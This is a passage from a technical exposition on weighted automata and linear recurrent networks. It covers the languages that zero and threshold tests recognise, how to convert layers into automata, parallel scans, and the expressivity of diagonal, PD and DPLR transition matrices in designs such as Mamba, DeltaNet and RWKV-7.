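Two states are enough to check both conditions. In the first state an opening bracket costs 1 and a closing one −1, and in the second state the signs are reversed. A path can switch once from the first state to the second. If it switches after t symbols, its total cost is

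s_t − (s_n − s_t) = 2s_t − s_n.

The automaton returns the minimum cost over all t from 0 to n. A path may start in the second state, which covers t = 0, and the symbol on which a path switches states counts with the first state's sign. The cost is −s_n for t = 0 and s_n for t = n, so the minimum can be 0 only if s_n = 0. The costs are then 2s_t, and their minimum is 0 only if no s_t is negative. On "()", the costs for t = 0, 1, 2 are 0, 2 and 0, so the automaton returns 0 and we accept. On ")(", they are 0, −2 and 0, so it returns −2 and we reject.

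Cortes and Mohri extended this to regular expressions. A string is a well-formed regular expression if its brackets are balanced and its neighbouring symbols fit together (a plus sign can't directly follow an opening bracket, for example). An ordinary finite automaton can check the neighbours. Over the tropical semiring, it gives strings that pass the weight 0 and all others the weight +∞, and we add this weight to the result of the bracket test. Mohri's 2001 paper draws a small automaton for regular expressions over {a, b} and notes that the membership test takes linear time. It also points out that students find the subject confusing because regular expressions describe regular languages, but the set of all regular expressions is not itself regular.

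### Each semiring misses some languages

The tropical semiring can't replace the reals for recognising palindromes, whatever S we choose. If p and p′ are different strings of length n, appending the reversal of p gives a palindrome after p but not after p′. The automaton must therefore have different state vectors after reading p and p′, so over {0, 1} it needs 2ⁿ state vectors for the strings of length n. Over the tropical semiring, each finite entry of the state vector is a starting weight plus the weights of n arrows. There are only finitely many arrow weights, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so the number of possible sums, and therefore of state vectors, grows only polynomially with n. For large n, this number is less than 2ⁿ.

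The reals in turn can't replace the tropical semiring for balanced brackets if S is finite. Multiplying the functions f − s for all s in S reduces the test to whether the weight is 0, so suppose that some automaton with d states returns 0 exactly on the balanced strings. Consider the string of n opening brackets, m closing ones, m opening ones and n closing ones, which is balanced if m ≤ n and unbalanced if m > n. With n fixed, its weight depends on m only through the entries of M_(ᵐ M_)ᵐ, which are sums of entries of the m-th power of M_( ⊗ M_). This matrix has d² rows, so the weight satisfies a linear recurrence of order d² in m. If n ≥ d², the weights for m = 0, 1, …, d² − 1 are all 0, so the recurrence makes all later weights 0 too. The automaton therefore also returns 0 on the unbalanced string with m = n + 1, which contradicts the assumption.

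In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri lists Dyck paths and palindromes among the languages that rational series over infinite fields can characterise, with balanced strings mapped to a zero sum. A zero sum shows that the numbers of opening and closing brackets agree, but by the argument above, a zero test cannot also check that no closing bracket comes too early. The balanced strings therefore have no zero test over the reals, although they have a context-free grammar. MIX has a zero test but no such grammar, so zero tests over the reals and context-free grammars are incomparable.

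### Complements, majorities and one-letter alphabets

If a zero test over a field recognises a non-regular language, no zero test over that field recognises its complement. This follows from a theorem by Restivo and Reutenauer, cited by Droste and Kuske, which says that a language is regular if its strings are exactly those with nonzero weight under one automaton and exactly those with weight zero under another. For example, a zero test can recognise the strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, but no automaton over the same field returns 0 on exactly the other strings.

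Jacob (1988), in *Generalized cancellation-and-permutation properties, regular languages and supports of rational series*, proved a more detailed restriction on the strings with nonzero weight, which are the ones a zero test rejects. For every k there is an N such that, if a string with nonzero weight contains N consecutive nonempty pieces, we can group some of these pieces into k adjacent blocks and delete any of the blocks, alone or together, without making the weight zero. The strings with nonzero weight need not form a regular language, but they share this property with regular languages. A regular language has it because a finite automaton reading a long string must visit the same state several times, and we can cut out the loops in between.

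We can use this property to show that no zero test recognises the strings with more a's than b's. Such a test would reject aᴺbᴺ. If we treat each b as one piece and set k = 1, Jacob's theorem gives a block of b's that we can delete so that the test still rejects. But the shorter string has more a's than b's, so the test should accept it.

If the alphabet has one letter and the weights are real, testing whether a string's weight is zero recognises only regular languages. This follows from the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, which implies that the accepted lengths are the union of a finite set and finitely many arithmetic progressions. For example, the function (1 − (−1)ⁿ)(n − 5) is zero exactly when n is even or n = 5.

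For rational weights, the usual proof first multiplies the weights by a common denominator, which makes them integers without changing which outputs are zero. We can also assume that the matrix M for the single letter is invertible, after leaving out finitely many lengths if needed. For an odd prime p that does not divide the determinant of M, some power Mᴷ equals the identity matrix modulo p, so Mᴷ = I + pB for an integer matrix B. Fix a remainder r modulo K. The output at length Km + r is βᵀ(I + pB)ᵐMʳα, and expanding the power gives terms with higher and higher powers of p. In the p-adic numbers, where a number is small if a high power of p divides it, this is a convergent power series in m. Such a series is either zero everywhere or has only finitely many integer zeros. The outputs at the lengths Km + r are therefore either all zero or zero at only finitely many of these lengths.

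The theorem needs a field that contains the rational numbers. Suppose instead that the weights are fractions of polynomials in a variable t, with coefficients modulo 2. A three-state automaton can then give aⁿ the weight (1 + t)ⁿ − tⁿ − 1. This weight is zero exactly when n is a power of 2, and the strings whose lengths are powers of 2 do not form a regular language.

### Threshold tests

A two-state weighted automaton can compute |w|_a − |w|_b, so testing whether the weight is greater than 0 recognises the strings with more a's than b's. When the weights are integers, threshold tests can also replace zero tests and their complements, because the function 1 − f² from the undecidability proof is positive exactly when f is zero, and f² is positive exactly when f is nonzero. Threshold tests can recognise non-regular languages even on a one-letter alphabet. If M is the rotation with rows (3/5,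 −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5), and the state vector starts at (1, 0), its first entry after n steps is cos(nθ), where θ is the rotation angle. Since θ is not a rational multiple of a full turn, the sign of this entry never becomes periodic, so the strings for which it is positive do not form a regular language.

There is another reason to prefer thresholds in language processing. In *The Generative Power of Probabilistic and Weighted Context-Free Grammars*, Fowler objects that the tests of Cortes and Mohri and of Søgaard treat weights as uninterpretable numbers. A parser discards unlikely analyses, so a filter should never accept a low weight and reject a higher one. The test for aⁿbⁿ breaks this rule because it accepts the weight 1 and rejects 2.

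Fowler also shows that a fixed threshold can be too strict. If the probabilities of all analyses add up to 1, fewer than 1/c analyses can have a probability above a threshold c, so only finitely many sentences pass. The same holds for an automaton whose outputs over all strings add up to 1. One of Fowler's remedies is to multiply the threshold by a constant g below 1 for each symbol in the sentence. For a weighted automaton, this is the same as dividing every transition weight by g and keeping the threshold fixed.

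Like a complicated set S, a threshold can contain too much information. Suppose an automaton has the state vector (x, 1), starts with x = 0, and replaces x with (x + b)/2 when it reads the bit b. On 110, x becomes 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. In general, the output is the reversed string written after a binary point. Some output lies between any two different thresholds from 0 to 1, so different thresholds give different languages. There are uncountably many thresholds but only countably many programs, so for most thresholds no program can recognise the language. Fowler attributes an argument of this kind to Michael Rabin, who introduced such thresholds, called cut-points, for probabilistic automata.

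Rabin avoided the problem by requiring a gap around the threshold. A probabilistic automaton's state vector contains the probability of each state, and its output is the probability of accepting. Suppose every output differs from the threshold by at least δ. If two prefixes lead to different answers on some continuation, their outputs there differ by at least 2δ, so the entries of their state vectors differ by at least 2δ in total. Only finitely many probability vectors can be that far apart, so finitely many ordinary states are enough and the language is regular. A probabilistic automaton that recognises a non-regular language must therefore have outputs arbitrarily close to its threshold.

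### How many digits the state needs

For any choice of weights and S, an automaton for binary palindromes has 2ⁿ different possible state vectors after n symbols, so it needs at least n bits to store the current one. The machine with the state vector (v, r, 2ᵗ, 1) has entries of about n bits. In the test with rotation matrices, the entries stay between −1 and 1, but their denominators are powers of 5 that grow with the string. Mohri therefore expects that a network would need high precision to learn such solutions robustly.

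Tests that only compare counts need far fewer bits. For MIX, the largest entry is at most 2n², which takes about 41 bits for a string of a million symbols. A palindrome test would need at least half a million bits by the middle of such a string. The one-state automaton with weights 2, 3 and 1/6 recognises the same language as the sum of squares, but its weight can have as many bits as the string has symbols. An automaton can therefore use much more precision than its language requires.

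## Turning a weighted automaton into a recurrent layer and back

A single linear recurrent layer that reads symbols from a finite alphabet computes exactly the functions that weighted automata compute. A layer with update h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t reproduces an automaton if we set A_t = M_{x_t}, b_t = 0 and h₀ = α. Its update is then the automaton's own, h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t−1}, and a final linear map with the weights β returns f(w). Converting a layer into an automaton takes more work, because a layer can have an added term, a matrix as its state, and a read-out that changes with the input.

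### Vectors as input

Networks read vectors, so we encode each symbol as a one-hot vector x, which has a 1 in the place for that symbol and 0s elsewhere. The sum A(x) = Σ_σ x(σ) M_σ then picks out the right matrix, and the update in full is

h_t(i) = Σ_{σ,j} M_σ(i, j) · x_t(σ) · h_{t−1}(j).

Every term of the update multiplies an entry of the input by an entry of the state, which makes the network second-order. The network is also linear if no activation function follows. Rabusseau, Li and Precup proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2019) that automata with n states and linear second-order networks with n units compute the same functions on one-hot inputs. The conversion reuses the same weights, so the rank of a function's Hankel matrix is also the smallest number of units that can compute it. For example, the product of counts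 |w|_a · |w|_b needs four units.

The network also accepts vectors that are not one-hot, which an automaton cannot read. Its output is linear in each input vector separately, so the outputs on strings determine all the others:

f(x₁, …, x_k) = Σ_w x₁(w₁) ⋯ x_k(w_k) · f(w), summed over all strings w of length k.

If the entries of each x_t are probabilities, this is the expected output for a string whose symbols we draw independently. Suppose the binary-value network receives (1/2, 1/2) three times. Its matrix at each step is the average of M_0 and M_1, with the rows (2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the state vector goes through

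(0, 1) → (1/2, 1) → (3/2, 1) → (7/2, 1).

The output 3.5 is the average of the numbers from 0 to 7.

Linearity in each input also restricts what the network can compute. If every input is a single real number u_t, the network can only return the product u₁ ⋯ u_k times a constant that depends on k. To compute the sum of the inputs, it must receive the vector (u_t, 1) at each step, and it can then use the matrix with rows (1, u_t) and (0, 1).

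Li and colleagues arrange the outputs on all strings of length k in a table with k indices, one for each position. The same formula gives each entry as a product with one matrix per index, and they relate it to matrix product states, which are products of this form that quantum physicists use to describe systems of many particles. For bits and k = 50, the table has 2⁵⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁵, but the binary-value automaton determines all of them with 12 numbers, the entries of two 2 × 2 matrices and two vectors.

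### The conversion procedure

To turn a layer into an automaton, we need the layer's input at each step to depend only on the current symbol. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Tabulate the layer.** Evaluate its rules for A_t and b_t at each symbol σ, which gives a matrix A_σ and a vector b_σ. The rules may be nonlinear, because only their values at these finitely many points matter.
2. **Flatten the state.** If the state is a d × m matrix, stack its columns into one vector of length dm. The layer multiplies every column by the same A_σ, so the new matrix has m copies of A_σ along its diagonal. If the layer multiplies its state from the right, stack the rows and use copies of A_σᵀ. Stack the added term in the same way.
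3. **Absorb the added term.** Append an entry that always equals 1. The matrix becomes M_σ = [A_σ, b_σ ; 0, 1].
4. **Absorb the read-out.** Suppose the output is q_σᵀh_t, where q_σ depends on the last symbol. Since h_t = M_σh_{t−1}, the output is also a linear function of the previous state. Append an entry that holds it, with the matrix [M_σ, 0 ; q_σᵀM_σ, 0], and let β select this entry.

For one output number, the automaton has at most dm + 2 states, and minimisation may remove some of them. The last entry of the initial vector is the output on the empty string. In their work on parallel computation, Merrill and colleagues apply the query to the state before the update, so the lower left block in step 4 becomes q_σᵀ.

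For the one-unit binary-value layer, h_t = 2h_{t−1} + x_t, step 1 gives A_0 = A_1 = 2, b_0 = 0 and b_1 = 1. Step 2 has nothing to flatten, and step 3 gives M_b = [2, b ; 0, 1], the familiar two-state machine. Now let the read-out depend on the last bit, with weight 1 after a 1 and weight 0 after a 0. The layer then returns the value of an odd number and 0 for an even one. Step 4 gives

M_0 = [2, 0, 0 ; 0, 1, 0 ; 0, 0, 0] and M_1 = [2, 1, 0 ; 0, 1, 0 ; 2, 1, 0].

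On 101 the state vector goes through

(0, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 1) → (2, 1, 0) → (5, 1, 5),

and the output is 5. The Hankel matrix of this function has rank 3, so the new read-out really does cost a state.

As an example of flattening, suppose a layer's state starts as the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the layer multiplies it by M_b for each bit b. After a string w, the state's rows are (2^{|w|}, val(w)) and (0, 1). Stacking the columns gives the vector (2^{|w|}, 0, val(w), 1), and the matrix that updates this vector contains two copies of M_b. The vector's second entry is always 0, so minimisation removes it.

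In the other direction, the automaton starts from its initial vector α, but many layers start from a zero state. Merrill and colleagues therefore begin every string with a start marker. The layer adds α at the marker, and b_t is 0 at every later step.

The equivalence lets us apply the rank theorem to networks. Merrill and colleagues consider a problem in which the layer reads a start node, a list of edges and a target node, and must decide whether a path leads from the start to the target. If the list of edges is empty, the answer is yes exactly when the two nodes are the same. The Hankel matrix therefore contains identity blocks of every size, so its rank is infinite and no single linear layer can output 1 for yes and 0 for no. This argument covers the recurrence with a linear read-out. A nonlinear function after the layer can produce functions outside the class, for instance by taking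 the reciprocal of a state entry that holds |w| + 1.

### When the matrix ignores the input

Some layers use the same matrix at every step:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t.

These layers are time-invariant, and S4 is a well-known example. Unrolling the recurrence and applying a fixed read-out c gives

f(w) = cᵀAⁿh₀ + Σ_j cᵀA^{n−j}B x_j.

The first term depends only on the length n. Each of the others depends on a single symbol and its distance from the end of the string. The outputs at all positions are therefore a convolution of the input with one fixed sequence of weights, plus the length term. *Decision S4* (2023) explains that the convolution makes training on long sequences efficient, and that the same layer can run step by step as a recurrence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute the layer when the numbers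 have logarithmically many bits, because its only matrix products are powers of A.

A sum of separate contributions must satisfy

f(00) + f(11) = f(01) + f(10),

because each side contains the contribution of each symbol at each position exactly once, and the length term twice. For parity, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. For |w|_a · |w|_b, we compare f(aa) + f(bb) = 0 with f(ab) + f(ba) = 2. Neither function has a time-invariant layer, however many units we allow. The binary value passes the test, since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and the layer with A = 2 and B = 1 computes it.

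If two units count the a's and b's, a nonlinear step after the layer can multiply the counts. Parity is harder to compute this way, because a ReLU network that receives only the number of 1s has finitely many linear pieces, so its output can't keep alternating between 0 and 1 as that number grows. If A may depend on the symbol, one unit can compute parity. Its state h starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1, so parity is (1 − h)/2.

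### Stacking layers

Suppose a second layer receives the state of the first and uses it only in its added term, as a linear function. On the symbol σ, its update is

h⁽²⁾_t = M⁽²⁾_σ h⁽²⁾_{t−1} + W_σ h⁽¹⁾_{t−1}.

The two states together then follow a single linear update with the matrix [M⁽¹⁾_σ, 0 ; W_σ, M⁽²⁾_σ]. Mohri uses this matrix to prove that a stack of linear automata is equivalent to one automaton with as many states as the stacked automata have in total. For example, let the first layer count a's, and let the second add the current count whenever it reads a b. The second layer then counts the pairs of an a and a later b, for which we already have a three-state automaton.

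A general automaton of the same size can compute any function that such a stack computes, but the stack has fewer weights. Four layers with 8 states each have 4 · 8² = 256 weights per symbol within the layers and 3 · 8² = 192 between neighbouring layers, for a total of 448. An unrestricted automaton with 32 states has 32² = 1,024 per symbol. Mohri expects the smaller number to make learning easier for processes that split into such stages.

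The stacked layers are still equivalent to a single automaton if the added term is a polynomial in the state of the layer below. For example, if the second layer adds the square of the first layer's count, the combined automaton can include an automaton that computes the square, though this may require many more states. Mohri considers layers that interact by multiplication. The equivalent automaton must then store every product of an entry from one layer's state and an entry from the other's, so it has d₁ · d₂ states instead of d₁ + d₂.

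If the second layer's matrix depends on the state below, there may be no equivalent automaton of any size. Let the first layer count the symbols read so far and the second multiply its state by that count:

c_t = c_{t−1} + 1 and p_t = c_t · p_{t−1}, with c₀ = 0 and p₀ = 1.

Over the first five symbols, p takes the values 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120. After n symbols the output is n!, which grows too fast for any weighted automaton. The growth bound doesn't apply here, even though each layer is linear in its own state, because the bound assumes finitely many matrices and the second layer multiplies by a larger factor at every step. A single layer could do the same if its input included the position t, so the conversion procedure excludes such inputs.

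Limiting the size of the factors does not restore the equivalence. Suppose the second layer multiplies by c_t/(c_t + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. Its state after n symbols is

1/2 · 2/3 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

and no weighted automaton computes this function either.

The stack does collapse into a single weighted automaton if the second layer's matrix and added term depend only on the current symbol and on a first-layer output that takes finitely many values. For example, let the first layer compute parity and the second double its state whenever the parity is odd. An automaton with two states, one for each parity, can replace both layers by doubling the weight on the arrows into the odd state. On 101 the parities are odd, odd and even, so starting from 1 the output is 4. Any fixed number format on a real computer has finitely many values, so every layer run on one has finitely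 many states. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes deep recurrent networks under this assumption as cascades of finite algebraic systems. The resulting automata can be far too large to write down, so exact arithmetic is often the more useful model.

### Rational recurrences

Researchers connected recurrent networks with weighted automata before the current linear designs appeared. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, called a recurrence rational if a weighted automaton computes each entry of its state. Their main example is a layer whose entries each follow

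c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + u_t,

where f_t, the "forget gate", lies between 0 and 1, and both f_t and u_t depend on the current symbol. The automaton is the binary-value machine with the factor f in place of 2 and the crossing weight u in place of the bit.

Several published networks fit this form, among them the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), whose gates depend on a short window of recent symbols. The automaton's states must then encode the window. For a window of two symbols, the construction of Peng and colleagues has 2|Σ| + 1 states, or 20,001 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For layers of the form h_t = A_σh_{t−1} + b_σ with full matrices and d units, they use 2d states. Half of these states always hold the value 1, so merging them leaves the d + 1 states of the conversion procedure.

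Peng and colleagues also designed a new network from a four-state automaton that combines patterns of one word and two words. They tested a two-layer version with 10 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 66.3, against 69.2 for the network based on the two-state automaton. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual recurrent design at the time, had a published score of 71.4 with 24 million parameters, although Peng and colleagues note that careful tuning can improve LSTMs considerably. Replacing addition with the maximum in the two-state version raised its perplexity to 71.7.

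They conjectured that LSTMs, Elman networks and gated recurrent units are not rational, because their updates apply nonlinear functions to the previous state. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) examined simplified versions in which every activation function takes only its extreme values. The simplified LSTM can count up at each a and down at each b, and it can stop at 0 because its gates detect whether the counter is 0. On aⁱbʲ it returns i − j if this is positive and 0 otherwise, which equals max(i, j) − j. The Hankel blocks for max(i, j) have unbounded rank on these strings, and subtracting j changes the rank by at most 1, so this LSTM is not rational.

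The simplified Elman networks and gated recurrent units have only finitely many states, so they are rational, contrary to the conjecture. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the matching automaton may still need very many states. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues also found that a stronger read-out can partly make up for a weaker recurrence. An LSTM needs one layer after the recurrence to recognise the strings aⁿbⁿ, and a QRNN needs two. But they constructed another language that a QRNN can't recognise with any number of these extra layers, although an LSTM needs none.

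### Evaluating the product in parallel

Part of the appeal of rational recurrences was their speed. A computer can evaluate them without going through the string one symbol at a time, because two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form. If the first is h ↦ A₁h + b₁ and the second is h ↦ A₂h + b₂, together they give

(A₂, b₂) • (A₁, b₁) = (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂).

This operation is associative, so we can group the updates in any way as long as we keep their order. For the one-unit binary-value layer, the string 1011 gives the pairs (2, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 1). In the first round, we combine neighbours and get (4, 2) for 10 and (4, 3) for 11. In the second round, we combine these and get (16, 4 · 2 + 3) = (16, 11), whose second entry is the value of 1011 in binary. Each round halves the number of pairs, so a string of 65,536 symbols takes 16 rounds.

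Training requires the state at every position, not only the last, so a second pass computes the other states from the intermediate results. For example, it gets the state after 101 by combining (4, 2) for 10 with (2, 1) for the next bit, which gives (8, 5). The two passes together are called a parallel scan. They take about twice as many rounds as computing the final product alone, but the number of combinations is still proportional to the length of the string.

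*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) emphasises that the scan needs only associativity, so the matrices need not commute or have inverses. A layer can therefore erase its state when it reads certain symbols. The scan also works over the tropical semiring. Composition of nonlinear updates is associative too, but composing many of them generally gives a function with no short description, whereas a product of d × d matrices is always another d × d matrix.

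The gradients for training follow a linear recurrence in the opposite direction. Let g_t be the derivative of the loss with respect to h_t, and let ε_t be the part that comes directly from the output at step t. Then

g_t = ε_t + A_{t+1}ᵀ g_{t+1},

so a second scan, from right to left, computes all the g_t. The derivative with respect to b_t is g_t, and the derivative with respect to A_t is g_t h_{t−1}ᵀ.

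The disadvantage is the computation needed to multiply matrices by matrices. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) gives the time with one processor per symbol as order d³ log n for dense matrices and d log n for diagonal ones. A dense scan also stores about d²n numbers, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes, and a diagonal scan stores about dn. With d = 64 and n = 65,536, going through the string one symbol at a time takes about 270 million multiplications, because each step multiplies a matrix by a vector. A dense scan takes at least 17 billion and stores about 270 million numbers, while a diagonal scan stores about 4 million. Mohri keeps dense matrices practical by using between 4 and 32 states.

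If a layer's matrices depend on the layer below, its scan can't start until the lower scan has finished, so K layers take about K log n rounds. A stack that collapses into one layer needs only one scan, but if every original layer has d states, the combined matrix has Kd rows. With dense multiplication, combining two of these matrices takes about K³d³ operations, compared with Kd³ in total for K separate layers.

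## Choosing the transition matrices and the number format

With unrestricted matrices and exact arithmetic, one linear recurrent layer can compute every function that a weighted automaton can compute. In practice, most designs allow only diagonal or nearly diagonal matrices, because multiplying dense matrices is slow, and hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Each restriction makes some of these functions impossible to compute.

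### Diagonal matrices

If A_t is diagonal, each entry of the state follows its own recurrence and receives nothing from the other entries. Let a_i(σ) be the i-th diagonal entry for the symbol σ, b_i(σ) the i-th added term and c_i the read-out weight. Starting from a zero state, the output is

f(w) = Σ_i c_i Σ_j b_i(w_j) · a_i(w_{j+1}) ⋯ a_i(w_n).

For the one-entry binary-value layer, the formula becomes Σ_j w_j · 2^{n−j}, which is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 for 101.

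Ordinary multiplication is commutative, so the contribution of position j depends only on the symbol there and on how often each symbol occurs later. Suppose we swap two neighbouring symbols and turn the string p·ab·s into p·ba·s. Every position in p and in s contributes the same as before, so the output changes by an amount that does not depend on p. (A nonzero starting state adds a term that depends only on the total counts, which the swap leaves alone.)

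The number of occurrences of the pattern ab breaks this rule. With s = b, the difference is f(abb) − f(bab) = 1 − 1 = 0 for the empty prefix, but f(aabb) − f(abab) = 1 − 2 = −1 for p = a. A single diagonal layer therefore can't compute this function, however many entries it has, although a three-state automaton can. Letting the read-out depend on the last symbol doesn't help, because all four strings end in b.

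Mamba, a widely used diagonal design, also mixes each input with a few of its neighbours before the recurrence, so in practice it can detect a short pattern directly. Counting the b's that have an odd number of a's before them is harder for it. Changing ab to ba lowers this count by 1 after an even number of a's and raises it by 1 after an odd number. If the alphabet has a third symbol that doesn't affect the count, we can put enough copies of it between the letters that a window of any given fixed size never contains two of them. Two diagonal layers can compute the function if their entries may be negative, since the lower layer can track the parity of the a's and the upper layer can add that parity to a running total at each b.

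The size of the diagonal entries also limits what a layer can compute. Mamba's diagonal entries are exponentials of negative numbers, so they lie between 0 and 1 (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*). A layer with such entries cannot use the factor 2 from the binary-value layer. With factors of at most 1 and bounded added terms, the state grows at most linearly with the length of the string, while the binary value grows exponentially. The layer can still use the update x → (x + b)/2, which produces the number given by the reversed string after a binary point.

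### One arrow out of each state

A PD matrix is a product PD, where P is a 0-1 matrix with a single 1 in each column and D is a diagonal matrix. Column j holds the weights of the arrows that leave state j, so in a PD layer every state has at most one outgoing arrow of nonzero weight per symbol, as in a deterministic weighted automaton. The added term b_t makes the layer more powerful than one such automaton, because b_t can start a new run at every position and the layer's state vector sums the runs.

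A PD layer can count the pattern ab with two entries, e (1 if the last symbol was an a) and c (the count):

A_a = [0, 0 ; 0, 1], b_a = (1, 0) and A_b = [0, 0 ; 1, 1], b_b = (0, 0).

On abab the state goes through (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (0, 2). A diagonal layer cannot move e into c. Every deterministic finite automaton also fits the PD form, because its matrices have a single 1 in each column.

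A single PD layer cannot compute the number of pairs of an a and a later b, which is n·m on the string aⁿbᵐ. Its outputs on aabᵐ and abᵐ should differ by m. The layer adds the same terms for both strings while reading the b's, so these terms cancel, and the difference depends on m only through the entries of the power A_bᵐ. Each entry is either zero or the product of the weights along a path of m arrows. Since each state has only one arrow for b, the path soon enters a cycle, and the product changes by a fixed factor each time around the cycle. Such entries can repeat, shrink exponentially or grow exponentially, but no fixed linear combination of them equals m for every m.

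### Diagonal plus rank one

A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, with entries u_i v_j. The simplest diagonal-plus-low-rank (DPLR) matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-one matrix, and this is enough to count the pairs. Let x be the number of a's so far and c the number of pairs. An a adds 1 to x through the recurrence's added term, and a b changes (x, c) to (x, c + x) with the matrix [1, 0 ; 1, 1]. This matrix is the identity plus a rank-one matrix with a single nonzero entry, so one DPLR layer can count the pairs, which no single PD layer can do.

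In fact, every 2 × 2 matrix has this form, because

[a, b ; c, d] = [a − c, 0 ; 0, d − b] + [c, b ; c, b],

and the last matrix has rank one. With three states, the form becomes a real restriction. The off-diagonal entries of a matrix D + uvᵀ satisfy

M(1, 2) · M(2, 3) · M(3, 1) = M(2, 1) · M(3, 2) · M(1, 3),

since both sides equal u₁u₂u₃v₁v₂v₃. For the matrix that moves state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A layer needs two steps for this permutation, one for each of two swaps.

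Existing designs restrict the form further. DeltaNet's matrices have the form I − βkkᵀ, which is always symmetric, where the number β and the vector k depend on the input. RWKV-7 uses matrices of the form diag(w) − λκ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ, which need not be symmetric, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

### Three circuit classes

The arguments above don't apply to a network with several layers and nonlinear steps between them, so researchers use circuit complexity instead. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, which is also its running time if gates on the same level run in parallel. In each class below, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n, and one simple rule describes the circuits for all lengths.

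| Class | Depth | Gates | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | constant | AND, OR, NOT and majority, with any number of inputs | |
| NC¹ | proportional to log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | multiply a sequence of permutations of five objects |
| PNC¹ | proportional to log n | addition, subtraction and multiplication of integers, with a final test for "greater than 0" | decide whether the upper left entry of a product of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 is positive |

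A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be turned into it by a very simple translation. TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, which is contained in PNC¹. Merrill and colleagues describe whether any of these classes differ as a long-standing open question.

Every linear recurrent network over the rationals that accepts a string when its final output is positive provably recognises a language in PNC¹. In a single layer, each matrix A_t depends only on the input at step t, so shallow circuits can compute all the matrices at the same time. A parallel scan then multiplies them in about log n rounds. The matrices have a fixed size, so each multiplication takes a constant number of arithmetic gates.

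Converting a PNC¹ circuit to ordinary Boolean gates gives a depth of about log n · log\* n, where log\* n is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For n = 65,536, log\* n is 4. Merrill and colleagues conclude that linear networks are nearly as easy to run in parallel as transformers, which need a depth of about log n.

### Building a general matrix from simple steps

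DPLR networks reach this upper limit. For every weighted automaton with rational weights, Merrill and colleagues construct a four-layer RWKV-7 and a four-layer DeltaNet that compute its weight exactly. One such automaton solves the matrix problem in the table, which is PNC¹-complete, so both designs can solve it too.

For RWKV-7 the basic operation is an overwrite, which replaces one entry of the state with a linear combination of the other entries. To apply a general d × d matrix, the layer keeps d scratch entries, writes the new values there, and then copies them back. The scratch entries are necessary because the old values must survive until the layer has computed all the new ones. In the binary-value machine, suppose the state vector is (2, 1) and the next bit is 1. With two scratch entries at the end, the four overwrites give

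(2, 1, 0, 0) → (2, 1, 5, 0) → (2, 1, 5, 1) → (5, 1, 5, 1) → (5, 1, 5, 1).

The last step copies a 1 onto a 1. In general, d states take 2d overwrites.

This creates a timing problem, because the layer performs only one overwrite per symbol. Merrill and colleagues solve it by dividing the string into blocks of m = 2d symbols. The product of a block's matrices is a single d × d matrix, which again takes only 2d overwrites, and the fourth layer performs them while the network reads the next block. The first three layers track the position modulo 2m and the last 2m symbols, and look up the next overwrite in a table.

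The fourth layer therefore always lags behind the input. It has yet to apply only the remaining overwrites for the previous block and the matrices for the current one, and the last 2m symbols determine both. The table also supplies a read-out vector that accounts for them, so the output is correct after every symbol.

DeltaNet takes more steps because its matrices are symmetric, and adding one entry to another is not a symmetric operation. Three DeltaNet steps can do it, with k = (1, 1) and β = 2, then k = (1, 0) and β = 1/2, and finally k = (1, 2) and β = 1/3. For example, the state (3, 1) goes through

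(3, 1) → (−5, −7) → (−5/2, −7) → (3, 4),

so the second entry is now the sum. Adding a multiple of an entry takes eight steps and a temporary entry, and a general d × d matrix takes 8d² + 5d + 1 steps.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they are impractical. For the two-state binary-value machine, the RWKV-7 table must distinguish 256 windows of eight bits. The DeltaNet construction uses blocks of 43 symbols, so its table must distinguish 2⁸⁶ windows, or about 8 · 10²⁵. Its step with k = (1, 1) and β = 2 also multiplies some vectors by −3. DeltaNets usually keep k at length 1 and cap β at 1 or 2, so that no step can lengthen the state vector. With these limits and bounded added terms, a layer's state grows at most linearly with input length, so the layer cannot compute the binary value, for the same reason as in Mamba.

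### Which differences depend on conjectures

Merrill and colleagues also prove that PD networks stay in NC¹ with any number of layers. A product of PD matrices is again a PD matrix, so a circuit can find each of its entries by following the single path from a state and multiplying the weights along it. Following the path is a finite-automaton problem, which NC¹ circuits can solve, and even TC⁰ circuits can multiply a list of numbers. For general matrices, each entry of the product is a sum over exponentially many paths.

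In the other direction, Merrill and colleagues show that a one-layer PD network recognises every language that a deterministic weighted automaton recognises with a threshold test at zero. This result covers only regular languages, because the automaton computes the weight of a string as a single product. The sign of that product depends only on whether some factor is zero and whether the number of negative factors is even, and an ordinary finite automaton can track both. PD layers can also recognise some non-regular languages because they have added terms. For example, with A_t = 1 and an added term of 1 for each a and −1 for each b, a one-entry layer recognises the strings with more a's than b's.

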